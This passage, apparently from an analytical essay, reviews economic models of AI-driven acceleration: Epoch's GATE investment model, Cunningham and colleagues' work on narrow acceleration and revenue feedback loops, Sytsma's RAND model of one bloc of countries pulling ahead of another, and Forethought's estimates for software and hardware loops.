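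In another calculation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output reaches infinity within six years. This calculation too leaves out bottlenecks. The result also depends on progress continuing to speed up without any minimum delay, and Ord argues that such growth is harder to achieve than recent economics-inspired models suggest. His objection applies especially to a loop that includes hardware, since engineers have to design, manufacture and install a better chip before anyone can use it.

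### How much an economy would choose to invest

GATE, a model that Epoch AI released in 2025, focuses on investment. A single planner divides the economy's output among consumption, AI chips, other capital, and research on hardware and software. Larger training runs let AI do a greater share of tasks, and the chips not used for training run the AI workers. The extra output then funds further investment.

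GATE assumes that enough training compute will eventually let AI do every task, and users can set that amount. The tasks are complements, research has diminishing returns, and the cost of expanding rises if the planner expands too quickly. The model uses these settings to calculate paths for investment, automation, wages and growth. With the default settings, growth rises far above any historical rate well before AI can do all the work, and the planner invests much more in AI than companies were at the time.

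That gap may exist because investors underestimate AI, or because they take account of obstacles that the planner doesn't face, such as uncertainty about whether the technology will work and whether rivals will take the profits. GATE's delays come mainly from the cost of rapid investment, so it barely represents firms that could use AI profitably but take years to reorganise. GATE can show that rapid acceleration is possible under its assumptions, but it can't show a leader pulling away from rivals, because one planner owns everything.

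### Acceleration that stays narrow

AI progress might also accelerate without generating much revenue. Cunningham and colleagues work out the conditions under which progress in AI's narrow ability to improve algorithms would speed up while progress in its broad, economically valuable ability slowed down.

Suppose that each 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the pace of further gains by 1.2 percent, but also weakens the effect of better algorithms on broad ability by 0.3 percent. Algorithmic progress accelerates because 1.2 is above 1, but broad ability does not, because 1.2 minus 0.3 is only 0.9. Each doubling of efficiency then makes algorithms improve about 15 percent faster and broad ability about 7 percent more slowly. Cunningham and colleagues call the −0.3 a *superelasticity* because it measures how an elasticity changes.

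AI progress could accelerate only in narrow abilities if AI lacks data on work where success is hard to judge. AI might then solve old problems in mathematics while improving slowly in management or medicine. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term.

Their best guess for the superelasticity of the Epoch Capabilities Index is nevertheless close to zero, because scores have risen steadily as developers multiplied training compute. This is only weak evidence that broad ability would keep up. Benchmarks tend to test things that are easy to score, so a widening gap between test scores and useful work might not show up in the index.

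A narrow acceleration can also stall on its own. If training requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI nearly eliminates the compute needed for one, the total falls by only about half. Further progress then depends on the other process, which AI may be bad at improving. But a narrow system could discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, and broad abilities might then improve quickly.

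### A loop that runs through revenue

Cunningham and colleagues then add money to their model. More capable AI brings in revenue, which buys compute for training, experiments and running AI researchers. The model can describe either a whole economy or a single company. If it describes a company, this loop could run without visibly affecting GDP, since one firm can grow enormously while national statistics hardly change.

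They haven't yet estimated the condition for this larger loop, but their other figures allow a rough attempt. If we ignore the data that customers generate and assume that a company's compute purchases rise in proportion to its revenue, acceleration requires

0.56 + 6.5v(1 + s) > 1

The 0.56 is the strength of the software loop if Anthropic's reported fourfold productivity gain is right. The 6.5 is the elasticity of capability with respect to compute, v is the proportional rise in revenue per index point, and s is compute's share of research spending. The term 6.5v comes from buying more training compute, and 6.5vs comes from buying more research compute.

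If s is two-thirds, v has to be above about 4 percent per point for revenue to make up for the weakness of the software loop. If the fourfold gain raises total research effort by only 3 percent per point, the software loop's strength falls to about 0.19 and v has to reach 7.5 percent.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, while the top score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year. That works out to about 8 percent more revenue per point, which is above both thresholds. At face value, this means AI companies may already be in a self-sustaining loop that includes their customers, even though the software loop alone is too weak to sustain itself.

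But that calculation assumes that better models caused all of the revenue growth. Revenue would have grown even if the models had stayed the same, because more people were finding uses for them. If half of the growth came from this diffusion, v is about 4 percent, which is roughly at the threshold in the favourable case and far too low in the other. Growth from diffusion also can't last, because a company eventually runs out of new customers for a given product.

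The loop is easier to sustain for one company whose rivals aren't improving than for an industry in which every company is. When a company improves its model, some of its new revenue comes from rivals' customers, and companies can't all gain revenue from one another at the same time. If they all tried to buy more chips at once, they would also push up the price.

Investors pay for most of what AI laboratories spend, so v should measure how much extra funding a better model attracts from all sources. During a boom, this could be much higher than the effect on sales, but afterwards it could be close to zero.

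### When a lead between economies widens

Unlike these models, *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, has a leader and a follower. It models two blocs of countries and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and how much hardware they have. The leader has a *decisive economic advantage* when those gaps reinforce one another so that the follower can't restore the balance in time to matter.

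The simplest version has plenty of hardware. Let x be the gap in technology and z the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale. After any initial head start has faded, they change according to

dx/dt = −ax + lz

dz/dt = qx − bz

The technology gap closes at rate a as the follower learns from the leader, and the gap in use closes at rate b. The leader learns from its wider use at rate l, and better technology widens its use at rate q. The gaps grow if lq is greater than ab, meaning that the two links between the gaps outweigh their two tendencies to close. This is the same shortcut as in the example of software and hardware.

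In one of Sytsma's illustrative cases, a and b are 0.2 and l and q are 0.9. Gaps measured on a logarithmic scale would double about once a year, so a twofold lead would become fourfold after about one year and sixteenfold after about two. If l and q were only 0.1, the leader would lose its advantage. Sytsma considers values from 0 to 1 for both, because nobody has measured them for the kind of AI in the model, which can replace human workers completely.

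A shortage of hardware slows the divergence. The leader can then use its AI more widely only by building more data centres, which it pays for out of its higher income. With Sytsma's values for how much income is reinvested in hardware, the gaps in the same example would take about four and a half years to double. The shortage also protects the leader, because a poorer follower can't afford to build as fast.

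A lasting lead doesn't require AI that improves itself. Advantages in capability, use and reinvestment can together produce one, even though each would fade by itself. Sytsma also finds that an intelligence explosion would be sufficient without the other two, but this follows almost directly from the model's definition of an intelligence explosion as a technology gap between the blocs that widens itself. If both blocs accelerated equally, the gap wouldn't grow, so the model wouldn't count this as an intelligence explosion.

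In effect, the definition includes the retention premise. Sytsma chose the strongest self-reinforcement in the simulations by assuming that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress would remain as a lasting gap after copying and leaks. No direct measurement supports that fraction.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. In about half of them, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96 percent of those involved a self-widening technology gap. These shares are weak evidence of what is likely, because the range chosen for the self-widening effect, −0.30 to 0.50, made it positive in more than 60 percent of draws.

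Sytsma tested a medium-strength package of measures to restrict the leader's chips and slow its research, which the follower adopted once the leader's income was five times its own. Among cases that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, the package prevented that gap in two-thirds when the technology gap was not self-reinforcing, but in only 6 percent when it was. A lead that depends on sales and construction gives rivals more time and more ways to interfere.

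### What changes if the loop needs customers

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* considers three feedback loops separately, and gives about a 50 percent chance that better software alone could sustain accelerating progress, 65 percent for better chip technology, and 80 percent for producing more chips. These are judgements, not estimates from a model, but the order is plausible. The loops most likely to sustain themselves are also the slowest and the hardest for one company to keep to itself, which counts against a single-system explosion.

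Data centres took between 15 months and five and a half years to build in the project timelines that Sytsma collected, and chip factories took between two and a half and six and a half years. If a company needs three months to train a model, a year to win customers and 15 months to build a data centre with the proceeds, one round takes two and a half years. The company can overlap these steps by borrowing and building early, but it can't fit many rounds into a few months. Local opposition can add delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 cancelled data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

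Rivals also learn from each round, because they can see which abilities customers pay for and can train their own models on the released model's answers. The company has even less control over hardware. If AI helps a chipmaker design a better chip, the chipmaker will want to sell it to every laboratory that can pay. Automating hardware research raises growth the most in Davidson and colleagues' model, but a leading AI company would find those gains the hardest to keep to itself.

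A revenue loop therefore fits acceleration across an industry over years much better than one company pulling ahead of the others in months. Evidence of slow adoption counts directly against the loop, because customers who take years to change how they work also take years to pay for the next data centre.

If software improvements alone can drive an acceleration, slow adoption and a small measured effect on GDP cannot rule one out. Evidence against it would have to come from inside AI laboratories, such as a finding that progress slows when automated researchers get no additional compute.

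The two kinds of loop could also run in sequence. Revenue and investment may pay for the chips that let AI do nearly all AI research, after which the software loop might no longer depend on that money. Adoption would then influence when a fast takeoff began but have little effect on its speed.
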